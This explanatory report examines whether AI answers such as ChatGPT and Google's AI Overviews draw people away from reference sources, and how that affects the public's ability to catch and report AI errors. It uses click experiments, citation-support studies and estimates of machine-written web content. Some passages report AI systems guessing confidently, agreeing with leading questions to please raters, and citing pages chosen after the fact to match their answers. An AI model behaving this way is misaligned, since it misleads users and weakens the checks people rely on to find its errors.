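# Declining reference sources and the public's ability to catch AI errors

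## How people check an AI answer, and what makes a source independent

A reference source is a page, site, community or record that people use to check whether a claim is true, such as an encyclopedia, a question-and-answer forum, a newspaper report or a court register. For years most people reached these sources through a search engine. Many now ask a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or read an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows on some results pages, usually above the links. These answers contain errors, and their makers ask users to check them. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises people to check important information "in more than one place". OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* recommends using ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source".

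Advice to check AI answers against other sources assumes that those sources exist, are accessible and are good. The worry is that AI products draw readers and contributors away from them. If so, readers will miss more wrong answers, and developers will hear about fewer of the faults they could fix. The second effect matters for AI safety because developers cannot foresee every use of their systems. They rely partly on informal oversight, in which users, journalists and others notice, publicise and report AI faults without any formal duty to do so.

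### How a chatbot or search summary produces an answer

Both products use a language model, software that a company trains on a very large body of text and that then generates new text a piece at a time. Without web search, the model answers from patterns it learned in training. *Language Models*, an introductory guide from 2023, explains that models depend heavily on their training data but "do not access that data exactly". With web search, which ChatGPT now has on by default, software first retrieves pages, and the model uses them as input to write a single text with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In Google's version, according to its guide for website owners, the ordinary ranking systems pull pages from the search index, and the model issues several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, also triggers searches for herbicides and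 for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why such text can be fluent and wrong. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate its training text. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model has little to separate the right date from 364 plausible wrong ones, and it produces a wrong date in the same confident wording as a right one. The theory also gives a rough lower bound on the error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes.

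Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests of model quality reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the average score only when *p* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the deduction is nine points. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists another cause in its summary of the field: later training rewards answers that human raters like, and raters like answers that agree with them, so the model may simply agree with someone who asks a leading question.

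Web search helps with obscure facts but introduces new errors. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that AI Overviews generally do not invent things in the way other products might, because Google designed them to show only what web results support. It also says that the system may misinterpret a page or miss its context, and that the web has little good material on some unusual queries. A retrieved page can also be wrong. In each case, the reader sees a confident answer with a link under it.

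### Four steps from a wrong answer to a correction

In an invented example, the town of Ostrey has a road bridge that opened in 1913, lost a span in a flood and reopened in 1931. A resident drafting the text of a plaque asks a chatbot when the bridge opened, and the chatbot answers 1931.

She first has to doubt the answer. Because 1931 is a plausible date for a bridge, her doubt must come from something else, perhaps a family photograph of the bridge from the 1920s or a habit of checking anything that will be cast in bronze. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, stress that the user still decides whether to check, however many checking tools sit beside the answer. Users can over-rely on AI by accepting a wrong answer or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one, so a resident who distrusted every answer would not be better off.

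Then she has to reach a source. She might open the Wikipedia article on the bridge, ask on a local history forum or look in the county's register of structures. Each of these is a cross-check, which means consulting a second source to test an answer. Most visits to such pages are not cross-checks, and a site's traffic figures do not distinguish her visit from that of someone idly reading about bridges. She may also fail to reach a source, because the newspaper archive requires a subscription or because she stops when her search brings up an AI summary that repeats 1931.

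Once she reaches the source, she can catch the error only if the page gives the correct opening date and she reads it properly. A page that mentions only "the 1931 bridge" would lead her to accept the wrong date. Even a good page may leave her with two dates and no way to choose between them.

The last step is telling other people or the developer about the error. If she corrects her plaque but tells no one, the next person to ask gets 1931 too. Google puts a "Bad overview" button under each AI Overview and attaches the user's latest query and its results to the feedback. OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button and a reporting form. But one complaint about one date gives a developer little to go on. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports reveal harms but that somebody has to aggregate them before anyone can act. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre,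 Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a fragmented system for reporting more serious faults, in which researchers who find a flaw often do not know where to report it and the organisations that receive reports rarely pass them on.

A break at any step loses the catch, so the chance of a catch cannot exceed the chance of getting through the weakest step.

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) offers a precedent for dividing the process this way. It describes four phases in which users expose harmful behaviour in algorithms: they notice something, raise awareness, form and test hypotheses, and obtain some remedy. Cases can move between phases out of order or end at any phase. The scheme deals mostly with bias and begins when someone encounters a problem in ordinary use. Nothing about a wrong date alerts the reader, so catching factual errors requires checking a source.

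People can catch some errors without consulting a source. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got answers ranging from 2 to 7, though anyone can see that there is only one. Readers can also catch an answer that says the Ostrey bridge opened in 1931 and carried troops to the front in 1914, or a column of figures that does not add up. What counts as absurd depends on the reader, since an engineer would reject a span length that a resident would copy down. When readers can see that an answer is absurd, they can skip the second and third steps and don't need an encyclopedia to catch the error. Absurd errors are also more likely than wrong dates to be shared as screenshots. The AI mistakes that become famous are therefore probably a poor sample of the ones people meet, and they reveal little about whether reference sources matter.

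### What makes a source independent

A source is independent when its errors do not come from the AI system being checked or from the material that misled that system. An independent source can still be wrong. An old guidebook, for example, may contain a misprint. Independence also depends on the answer being checked, so a page that is independent for one error may be useless for catching another.

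The question is older than chatbots. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up which experts a person should trust, and a common intuition in that debate is that several experts are worth more when they are more independent of one another. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the resident thinks the chatbot's date has an 80% chance of being right, and a second source agrees with it. Let *a* be the probability of agreement if the date is right and *b* the probability of agreement if it is wrong. Her confidence should now be

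0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*).

How much the check raises her confidence depends mostly on *b*. For an independent source that is usually correct, *a* might be 0.95. That source would agree with a wrong date only if it happened to give the same wrong year, so *b* might be 0.01, and her confidence would rise above 99%. If the source copied its date from the chatbot, it agrees whether the date is right or wrong, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and her confidence stays at 80%.

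Readers can open the link a chatbot supplies to check citation support, meaning whether the cited page contains what the answer claims. This will expose the mistake if the chatbot misread an accurate page about the flood repairs. But if the chatbot repeated an error from the page, readers will find the same error there, so citation support is worth checking but does not establish that the answer is true.

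An AI system may also cite a page it did not use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model answering that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may cite a document because it drew the answer from it, because the document agrees with an answer it already had, or merely because the document contains the word "Berlin". Khan and Bhuyan (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available. If a system picks pages because they match its answer, pages that give a different answer have less chance of appearing, and the user sees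 a selection that leans towards agreement. This makes a cited page a less independent check, even though a page the model never used cannot have caused the error.

A second chatbot is a weaker check than it looks because, even if it comes from another company and has no access to the first conversation, it may have learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures the overlap by taking the questions that two models both get wrong and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. On a question with three wrong options, random choice would produce a match one time in three. The models match more often than that, including models from different companies. If *b* were one half, agreement from a second chatbot would move the resident from 80% to about 88%. Polling a dozen chatbots doesn't solve the problem because, as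 *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) explains, when models fail together, the majority answer is the shared mistake. Disagreement between two chatbots is more useful, since at least one of them must be wrong. If the second chatbot links to the county register and the resident opens it, her source is the register rather than the chatbot.

A Wikipedia article that the model learned from usually passes the test. The model holds no exact copy of the article, so it can give a date as 1931 when the article has always had 1913, and a reader who checks the article will find the error. The article fails the test if it had 1931 when the model was trained and still does. If an editor has since corrected the date, the article is a good check again, but the model will keep repeating the old date until its developer retrains it or a web search brings in the new one.

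The hardest case is a machine-written page, a web page whose text a language model generated or revised. Suppose a local society used a model to turn the county register into readable prose, and a member checked the dates against the register. Any errors on that page would have nothing to do with the resident's chatbot. Now suppose a travel site produced ten thousand bridge histories by asking a chatbot for them. Its date of 1931 may repeat the same error. This would be circular sourcing, in which a second source seems to confirm a claim that it took from the first. The two pages could look identical to the resident. Their independence depends on how they were produced, and few pages include that information.

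### Three ways a source can decline

A source can lose readers without getting worse. A clerk updates the Ostrey register every week, but fewer people open it because a search summary gives them a date first. Anyone who does open it can catch an error in the summary as easily as before.

A reference source can also lose the people who maintain it, and their number can collapse well before the content does. If the volunteers who look after the Wikipedia article on the bridge leave, readers may not notice for a long time, since the opening year will not change. The article becomes wrong when the council closes the bridge and nobody records it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) give a simple equation in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that shows this lag. A stock of shared knowledge *G* loses a fraction δ in each period and gains λ*e* from people's effort *e*, so the next period's stock is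 (1 − δ)*G* + λ*e*. With invented values of δ = 0.1 and λ*e* = 0.08, the stock holds steady at 0.8. If effort halves, the stock falls only to 0.76 in the next period, but it will keep falling towards 0.4.

Their equation simplifies a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which AI answers each person's immediate question, people make less effort, and the shared knowledge that AI also depends on shrinks. Kallel and El Louadi consider this collapse possible but not guaranteed. It requires people to cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and the original model does not estimate how sharply they do. People may put the effort they save into other work that adds to shared knowledge. Contributions that disappear from a public forum may also have moved to private chats and company wikis, where the knowledge survives. But people outside a company cannot use its wiki to check a doubtful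 date.

Finally, a source's content can get worse or stop being independent even as its readers and contributors increase. A local news site might double its output and audience by having reporters publish chatbot drafts, one of which wrongly says the bridge opened in 1931. Loss of independence is especially hard to detect because average accuracy may not change. If one in fifty of the site's claims was wrong before and one in fifty is wrong now, an accuracy audit will find no difference. But if the errors used to be the site's own and now come from the chatbot, the site is much less useful for catching that chatbot's errors.

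### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that declining reference sources weaken the public's oversight of AI rests on five premises. It concerns the share of AI errors that people catch, because the number caught could also fall if models made fewer errors.

1. People check AI answers. Browsing records would count against this if they showed that people seldom open or search for anything after reading an answer. Surveys in which people report that they check are weaker evidence, since checking is what a sensible person is supposed to do. If the premise is false, the decline of sources costs little oversight, but only because there was little to begin with.

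2. They check against independent sources. The contrary evidence would be logs in which most checking consists of asking another chatbot, rereading the AI Overview or asking the same chatbot whether it is sure.

3. Those sources are declining. Steady readership, steady maintenance and steady quality would refute this for a given source. A drop in visits alone does not prove it, because the lost visits may never have been cross-checks, and people may have moved to another source that is just as good.

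4. Checking finds errors. The best test gives people wrong answers and decides at random who can consult other sources. If those with access accept the wrong answers about as often as those without, the premise fails. Comparing people who chose to check with people who did not is less reliable, since the checkers may have had harder questions or more doubts from the start. A fair test also has to count the right answers that checking leads people to abandon.

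5. Catches lead to corrections. This would fail if reports piled up while the faults remained, or if developers found nearly all the faults they fix through their own testing. It can hold for some faults and fail for others: a developer can block one notorious answer in an afternoon and leave untouched the tendency to mistake a reopening for an opening.

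## Google's AI Overviews and visits to the pages behind an answer

People have to choose to open a chatbot, whereas Google puts AI Overviews on its results page by default. Google counted more than 2 billion users of the feature in July 2025, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes it as arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI. If AI answers draw readers away from reference sources, the effect should show up here. There is now good evidence that Overviews reduce visits to outside pages. It is far less clear how much they reduce fact-checking, because people probably made most of those visits for other reasons.

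### From a ranked list to one answer

Google says that it shows an Overview when it expects AI to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the answer. It says it limits Overviews on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. It does not publish the criteria, so researchers infer them by submitting thousands of queries and recording what appears. Xu and colleagues got an Overview for 64.7% of queries that opened with a question word such as "how" or "when", and for 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types "when did the Ostrey bridge open" is therefore much more likely to get an AI answer than someone who types "Ostrey bridge". Overviews also appeared more often for health queries (26.6%) than for politics queries (7.5%).

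A version of Gemini, Google's language model, works alongside the ordinary ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things, to write the answer. The typical Overview that Xu and colleagues collected contained about a dozen factual claims and cited eight pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout that highlights up to three sources beside the text on a desktop screen and may show none on a phone until the reader taps "Show more". Google usually places the Overview above every other result.

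In a ranked list, readers see several titles and publishers and decide which to open. In an Overview, the model has already chosen and merged the sources, which may hide any disagreement between them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, made before the match had taken place. The Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but the only one that said he had won was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A list would have shown the post under the account's name, next to pages that did not say Paul had won.

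Grossman and colleagues also submitted 1,000 debate questions on subjects such as military robots and immigration law. A third of the Overviews opened with "yes" or "no", even when the text went on to give both sides.

Overviews are also harder to reproduce than a list of results. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, the two lists of ordinary results scored 0.86 for similarity, where 1 means identical rankings. The Overviews' source lists scored 0.69. Trivial edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", lowered that score to 0.49. The wording of the answer tended to change with the sources. This makes problems harder to report, because a developer or journalist who repeats a user's query may not get the answer the user complained about.

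### How often Overviews appear

Published estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview appear to conflict. In the United States, Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of 55,393 queries in March and April 2026. In a US experiment a few weeks earlier, about 42% of participants' searches triggered one.

The gap comes mainly from the choice of queries. Xu and colleagues took theirs from Google Trends, which lists searches currently popular or rising fast. Half were about sport, and only 8% began with a question word. Many concerned events still in progress, for which Google says it limits Overviews. The experiment instead recorded its participants' own searches. Grossman and colleagues sampled both kinds of query in December 2025 and found a similar gap. Overviews appeared on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries and on 8.1% of trending ones. Among the trending queries, the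 rate was 4.8% for those that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones.

The 42% figure is the better estimate of how often Overviews appear in everyday searches on a computer, while 13.7% applies to queries about the news of the day. Neither figure is fixed. Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, found Overviews on 18% of ordinary searches from March 2025, so coverage has probably grown a good deal since.

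### The experiment that hid Overviews

The best evidence on clicks comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomised experiment run on people's own computers. Agarwal and Sen recruited US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular activity. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

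The extension randomly assigned 1,065 people to three groups. It changed nothing for 396 of them. In the second group, of 374 people, it removed every Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chat-style version of search, whenever they searched. Over 95% of the people in the unchanged and hidden-Overview groups later said they had noticed no change or were not sure.

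The extension recorded when Google tried to show an Overview, even if the extension then hid it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare searches that triggered an Overview between people who saw it and people who did not. They counted organic clicks, which are non-ad clicks from the results page to outside websites, and zero-click searches, which end without any such click.

| Measure | Ordinary Google | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
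|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview: organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| Searches that triggered an Overview: share with no click | 72% | 54% | – |
| Other searches: organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |
| Other searches: share with no click | 50% | 47% | – |
| All searches: organic clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| All searches: share with no click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

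Overviews cut organic clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared and raised the share of zero-click searches by a third. The two groups hardly differed on searches that had no Overview for the extension to hide, as one would expect if the Overviews caused the gap. Clicks on ads and on Google's own pages showed no clear change.

Across all Google searches, clicks fell by about 19%, from an average of 0.64 to 0.52. This is smaller than the 38% fall because most searches had no Overview. The 38% is easy to misquote as the fall in all clicks from Google. The 19% will rise if Google shows Overviews more often.

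Agarwal and Sen have since revised the paper, and the results barely changed. The trade publication PPC Land gives the June 2026 figures as 0.37 clicks with an Overview and 0.62 without, a fall of 39.8%. After the first two weeks, Agarwal and Sen also swapped the two groups among the roughly 60% of participants who kept the extension. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, people who began seeing Overviews clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more.

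Nearly all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding Overviews further down made no difference. Google chooses the position, so the lower ones may appear in searches where people would have clicked anyway. The top-ranked result lost the most, getting 0.12 clicks per search with an Overview at the top of the page and 0.23 without one. In the revised analysis, the effect appears only for informational searches, the kind people make to learn something or check a fact. Searches for a particular website or for something to buy showed no measurable change, though there were fewer of them.

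At the end of the study, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Those who had seen Overviews and those who had not gave almost identical scores, around 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. These ratings are weaker evidence than the click counts. Agarwal conceded to Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might not remember small gains in convenience when asked two weeks later. The ratings also reflect how good the information seemed to participants, so someone who believed a wrong date in an Overview had no reason to rate Google lower.

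People did notice AI Mode, and many disliked it. Far more participants left that group than the other two, and some installed other extensions that forced Google back to plain web results. Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search and rated their satisfaction about a point lower than the ordinary-Google group did. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory, because the people who put up with AI Mode for two weeks were not a random sample of those assigned to it. Ratings would probably have been even lower if the people who left had stayed. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search, which if anything overstates clicks per search.

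The experiment lasted two weeks and included only paid volunteers on desktop computers. It doesn't show what people do on phones, where the small screen leaves less room for anything below the Overview, or what they do after years of using the feature.

### Earlier evidence from browsing records

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* had reported a similar pattern in July 2025. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults that March and recovered 68,879 distinct Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without.

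Google did not assign these summaries at random. It shows them more often on questions than on other searches, and people may be able to settle many questions without clicking even when there is no summary. Chapekis and colleagues at Pew adjusted for the wording and length of the query and for each person's habits. The differences remained, but they make no causal claim. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some pages will have differed from what the person saw in March. Google criticized the original report for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The experiment has neither weakness and found a proportionally similar effect, so Pew's result now looks about right.

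Pew's 1% and the experiment's 7 or 8% both measure clicks on links inside Overviews, and they are closer than they look because their denominators differ. Pew's figure is a share of all visits to pages with a summary, most of which led to no click, while the experiment's is a share of organic clicks. As a share of clicks, Pew's figure is one in nine, or about 11%. The experiment recorded 0.37 clicks per search, and 7 or 8% of that is one click on a cited source for every 35 to 40 Overviews.

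### Google's defence

Google denies that its AI features are reducing traffic to websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that total organic clicks to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid added that people search more and ask longer questions when they have Overviews, that each results page now carries more links, and that traffic is shifting between sites, towards forums, videos and first-hand reviews. Reid conceded that someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may not click further, but attributed reports of steep declines to flawed methods, isolated examples and losses that predated the AI features.

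Reid's stable totals and Agarwal and Sen's experimental results could both be right. Agarwal and Sen compared people with and without Overviews over the same weeks, whereas Reid compared one year with the next. A fall from 0.64 to 0.52 clicks per search would leave total clicks unchanged if people made 23% more searches. Searches could grow that much for many reasons, and the experiment provides little evidence that Overviews are one of them. Over the two weeks, participants who saw Overviews made about five more searches each than those who did not, on a base of about 93, with a margin of error from 12 fewer to 22 more. That range is too wide to rule out a real increase, and two weeks is too short to see whether people gradually start asking Google new kinds of question.

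Reid also wrote that Google was sending slightly more quality clicks than a year earlier. Google defines these as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* summarises a 2026 interview in which Reid said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves.

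The revised experiment tested this. In both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, and about four in ten clicks led back to the results page. Time spent on the sites did not differ measurably either. The hidden-Overview group made 62 clicks per 100 searches, and the ordinary group made 37. If the extra 25 clicks had all led to visits of ten seconds or less, about half of the hidden-Overview group's visits would have been that short. So the strong version of Google's claim looks wrong, at least for these users. A weaker version might still be true. Sen told Seufert that Google may be measuring a later outcome, such as purchases, or may see patterns in its far larger data that a sample of a thousand people can't reveal.

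Google has not released the data that would settle the question. In July 2026 Nick Fox, another senior Google executive, said that AI features were sending websites billions of clicks a week and that Search as a whole was sending billions a day. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, points out that outsiders cannot check either number. Even if both are accurate, they are too vague to be of much use. If "billions" can mean anything from two to nine billion, AI features could account for anywhere from 3% to 64% of all clicks from Search.

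Newer figures from outside Google have not changed the overall findings. In November 2026, Radsch (2026) repeated the revised experimental results in *No Cure Without Evidence?* and called them unambiguous. Radsch runs a media-policy centre at the Open Markets Institute and wants regulators to act against Google. The results support that description for clicks, but give less support to the article's claim that users gain nothing, which rests on the satisfaction survey. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026), published the same month, describes a site that opted out of the AI features to see how many clicks they had contributed. The 21% estimate is well above what the experiment would suggest, but it comes from a single site and includes AI Mode. Losses also vary between sites. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern,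 2026) reports an estimate of only about 5% fewer search referrals for Wikipedia.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Fewer visits would matter less if Overviews reliably matched their sources. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 7,583 Overviews they collected. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into 98,020 single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its Overview cited. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98 of them.

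The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, though sometimes only loosely. For another 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages contradicted one another. One Overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Xu and colleagues could not find the remaining 7.0% of claims in any cited page. One Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through AXS, but none of its sources mentioned AXS.

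Both percentages are probably too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, which supplied 14% of the citations, so some "missing" claims may have had support there. If every doubtful claim in an Overview with such a citation was supported, the combined 11% would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries probably raised the percentages too, because Overviews gave live temperatures and the cited forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%.

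These figures measure whether the cited sources support the claims, so the rate of false statements could be higher or lower. But small rates per claim add up when an Overview makes a dozen claims. Only 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim, and there was about one claim that conflicted with its sources for every two Overviews.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether Overviews cite less credible websites than the ones Google ranks. They scored sites from 0 to 1 using a published index of credibility ratings, on which Reuters gets 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. Cited sites averaged 0.73, and links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. Much of that gap comes from the bottom of the page, since half of all first-page links led to social media, video and similar sites. The top three results alone scored slightly higher than the cited sites, at 0.75 against 0.74. The experiment found the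 biggest losses of clicks among these top three, so the pages people stop opening are, if anything, slightly more credible than the ones the Overview cites, though the difference is too small to matter much to someone checking a date. The credibility of the cited sites was also largely unrelated to how accurately Overviews reported them.

### Why a lost click is not a lost check

The experiment does not show that Overviews cut checking by 38%, because participants whose Overviews were hidden had no AI answer from Google to check. For example, a participant in that group who searched for the year a bridge opened and clicked the county register would be using the register to find the answer.

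The click totals don't show how much checking people do. Suppose people make 61 clicks in 100 searches without Overviews, six of them to compare one page with another, and 38 clicks in 100 searches with Overviews. If checks fell in proportion to clicks, about four would remain. If all the lost clicks came from people who only wanted a quick answer, there would still be six. If some people distrust AI and open pages to check its answers, there could be ten. Agarwal and Sen did not ask participants why they clicked, so their data don't show which of these happened.

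Readers can also check an Overview without clicking, by comparing it with the short extracts under the results below it. Xu and colleagues found that 70% of the sites cited in an Overview also appeared somewhere on the first page of results, so this test is weaker than it seems because the reader may be comparing the summary with its own sources. Other people check by running a second search. If many did so, those who saw Overviews should have searched noticeably more, but the difference in search counts was small and uncertain.

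The click data can set an upper limit on how often people check Overviews. In the experiment, 72% of searches with an Overview ended without a visit to any outside page, so at most 28% can have included a check that involved opening a page from those results. The true share must be lower, because many of those clicks had other purposes. The limit is far lower for checking whether a cited source supports the Overview, since people opened about one cited source for every 35 to 40 Overviews. Readers who never open the cited page about Artemis II have little chance of learning that it contradicts the Overview.

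Google argues that Overviews mainly remove bounce clicks. A visitor who opens a page, reads one date and leaves within ten seconds is worth very little to a publisher, but may have successfully checked that date. If Google were right, publishers would have less to complain about, but the loss to checking could be larger than the click totals suggest.

The experiment did not measure whether people end up believing more false things. Someone who skips the county register because of an Overview loses nothing if the Overview gave the right year, but misses the correct date if it wrongly gave 1931, whether or not the visit would have counted as a check. To find out how often each happens, researchers would have to hide Overviews at random, as Agarwal and Sen did, and then test what participants had learned.

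## Machine-written pages in search results and AI citations

Readers who distrust an AI Overview can check it against the pages listed below it, but this is only as reliable as those pages. People have complained for years that search results are filling up with junk, and since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many have blamed AI for writing it. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how many pages are machine-written, but much less about whether the pages readers find when they check have become less accurate.

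### Spam in product searches, 2022 to 2023

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the first 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They used affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader buys the product, as their main sign of commercial spam.

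Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages that Startpage returned and 42% of those from Bing. For the same searches, the share was 18% on a simple search engine that only matches words. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their text was more repetitive.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking system during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next one. By the end, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and Bing had started out worse but improved a lot. But the vocabulary of the pages became more repetitive on all three services, so the answer to the question in the title is not a clear yes. Repetitive vocabulary is only a rough sign of low effort, and a repetitive page can still be accurate.

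Google objected that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of other searches people make, as Confino (2024) reported in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*. This objection is reasonable, because reviews attract spam by earning commissions, and a page stating the year a bridge opened earns none. Google added that outside testers had rated its results well above its rivals' on other kinds of search, but that comparison doesn't show whether Google's own results have become worse over time.

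### Later measurements of search results

No study seems to have tracked the accuracy of ordinary search results over several years yet. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of Google's first-page links over 40 days in 2026, but there are no earlier figures to compare those scores with.

For *DeGenTWeb* (2026), He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles between February and August 2025 and looked in the results for websites whose text is mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches and in the top twenty for 63.5%.

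Software that detects machine-written text makes many mistakes on single pages, so the researchers judged whole sites from 15 pages each. In tests, this method wrongly flagged about one in 800 human-written sites and missed around 2% of machine-written ones. But it works badly on the newest models, and it caught none of the 67 sites the researchers built in September 2026 with the website builder Wix. They could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that Bing returned. Of the sites they classified, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and the true share is probably higher.

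Bing hardly seemed to penalise these sites, whose median position was 12th, compared with 11th for other sites. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) describes a seemingly conflicting analysis by Graphite, a commercial firm, which found that machine-written articles do far worse than human ones in search. Both findings could be right, because comparing positions within the top twenty doesn't measure how many machine-written sites Bing left out of it.

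About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had existed before 2023, so a long-established address is weak evidence that a person wrote the content. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Many machine-written sites also share an owner, so finding the same claim on two of them may not be independent confirmation. One group of 18 sites, with over 290,000 posts between them, sends its advertising income to a single account, and each site credits all its articles to one fictitious author.

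### Why machine-written does not mean false

A detector estimates whether a language model wrote or revised a text. It doesn't test whether the text is true, or whether the page is independent of the answer someone wants to check.

A page can fail any one of these tests and pass the others. A machine-written page can be accurate and independent if someone has checked it against the original records, and many false pages involve no AI. If a reporter gets the correct opening date for a bridge from a chatbot and then writes the article by hand, the article is true and human-written but useless for checking that chatbot.

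Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that language models had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. They found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text lowers the web's factual accuracy, according to the abstract quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). They tested six common beliefs about AI text, and The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that the evidence supported only two: that AI text makes the web more uniform in meaning and more cheerful in tone. The accuracy result is somewhat reassuring, but the test may have been too weak to detect a real decline.

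### How much of the web is machine-written

The most careful estimate so far is that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated, or that a person had written and AI had edited. The estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages dating back to January 2019 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share has recently been growing by about eight percentage points a year.

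Much of their work went into correcting for detector errors. To measure false alarms, they ran the detectors on pages archived before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. To measure misses, they used collections of text of known origin. Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of the fully machine-written English text in these collections.

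An invented example shows how the correction works. Suppose the detector flags 20% of today's English pages, and *x* is the true machine-written share. The flags consist of the machine-written pages it catches and the human-written pages it wrongly flags, so

0.725*x* + 0.045(1 − *x*) = 0.20,

which gives *x* of about 23%. Here the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. On mixed-language pages a raw count would be badly misleading. Visokay and colleagues estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page and used a second detector on English text. They also ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, which supports treating the main detector's flags on old pages as false alarms.

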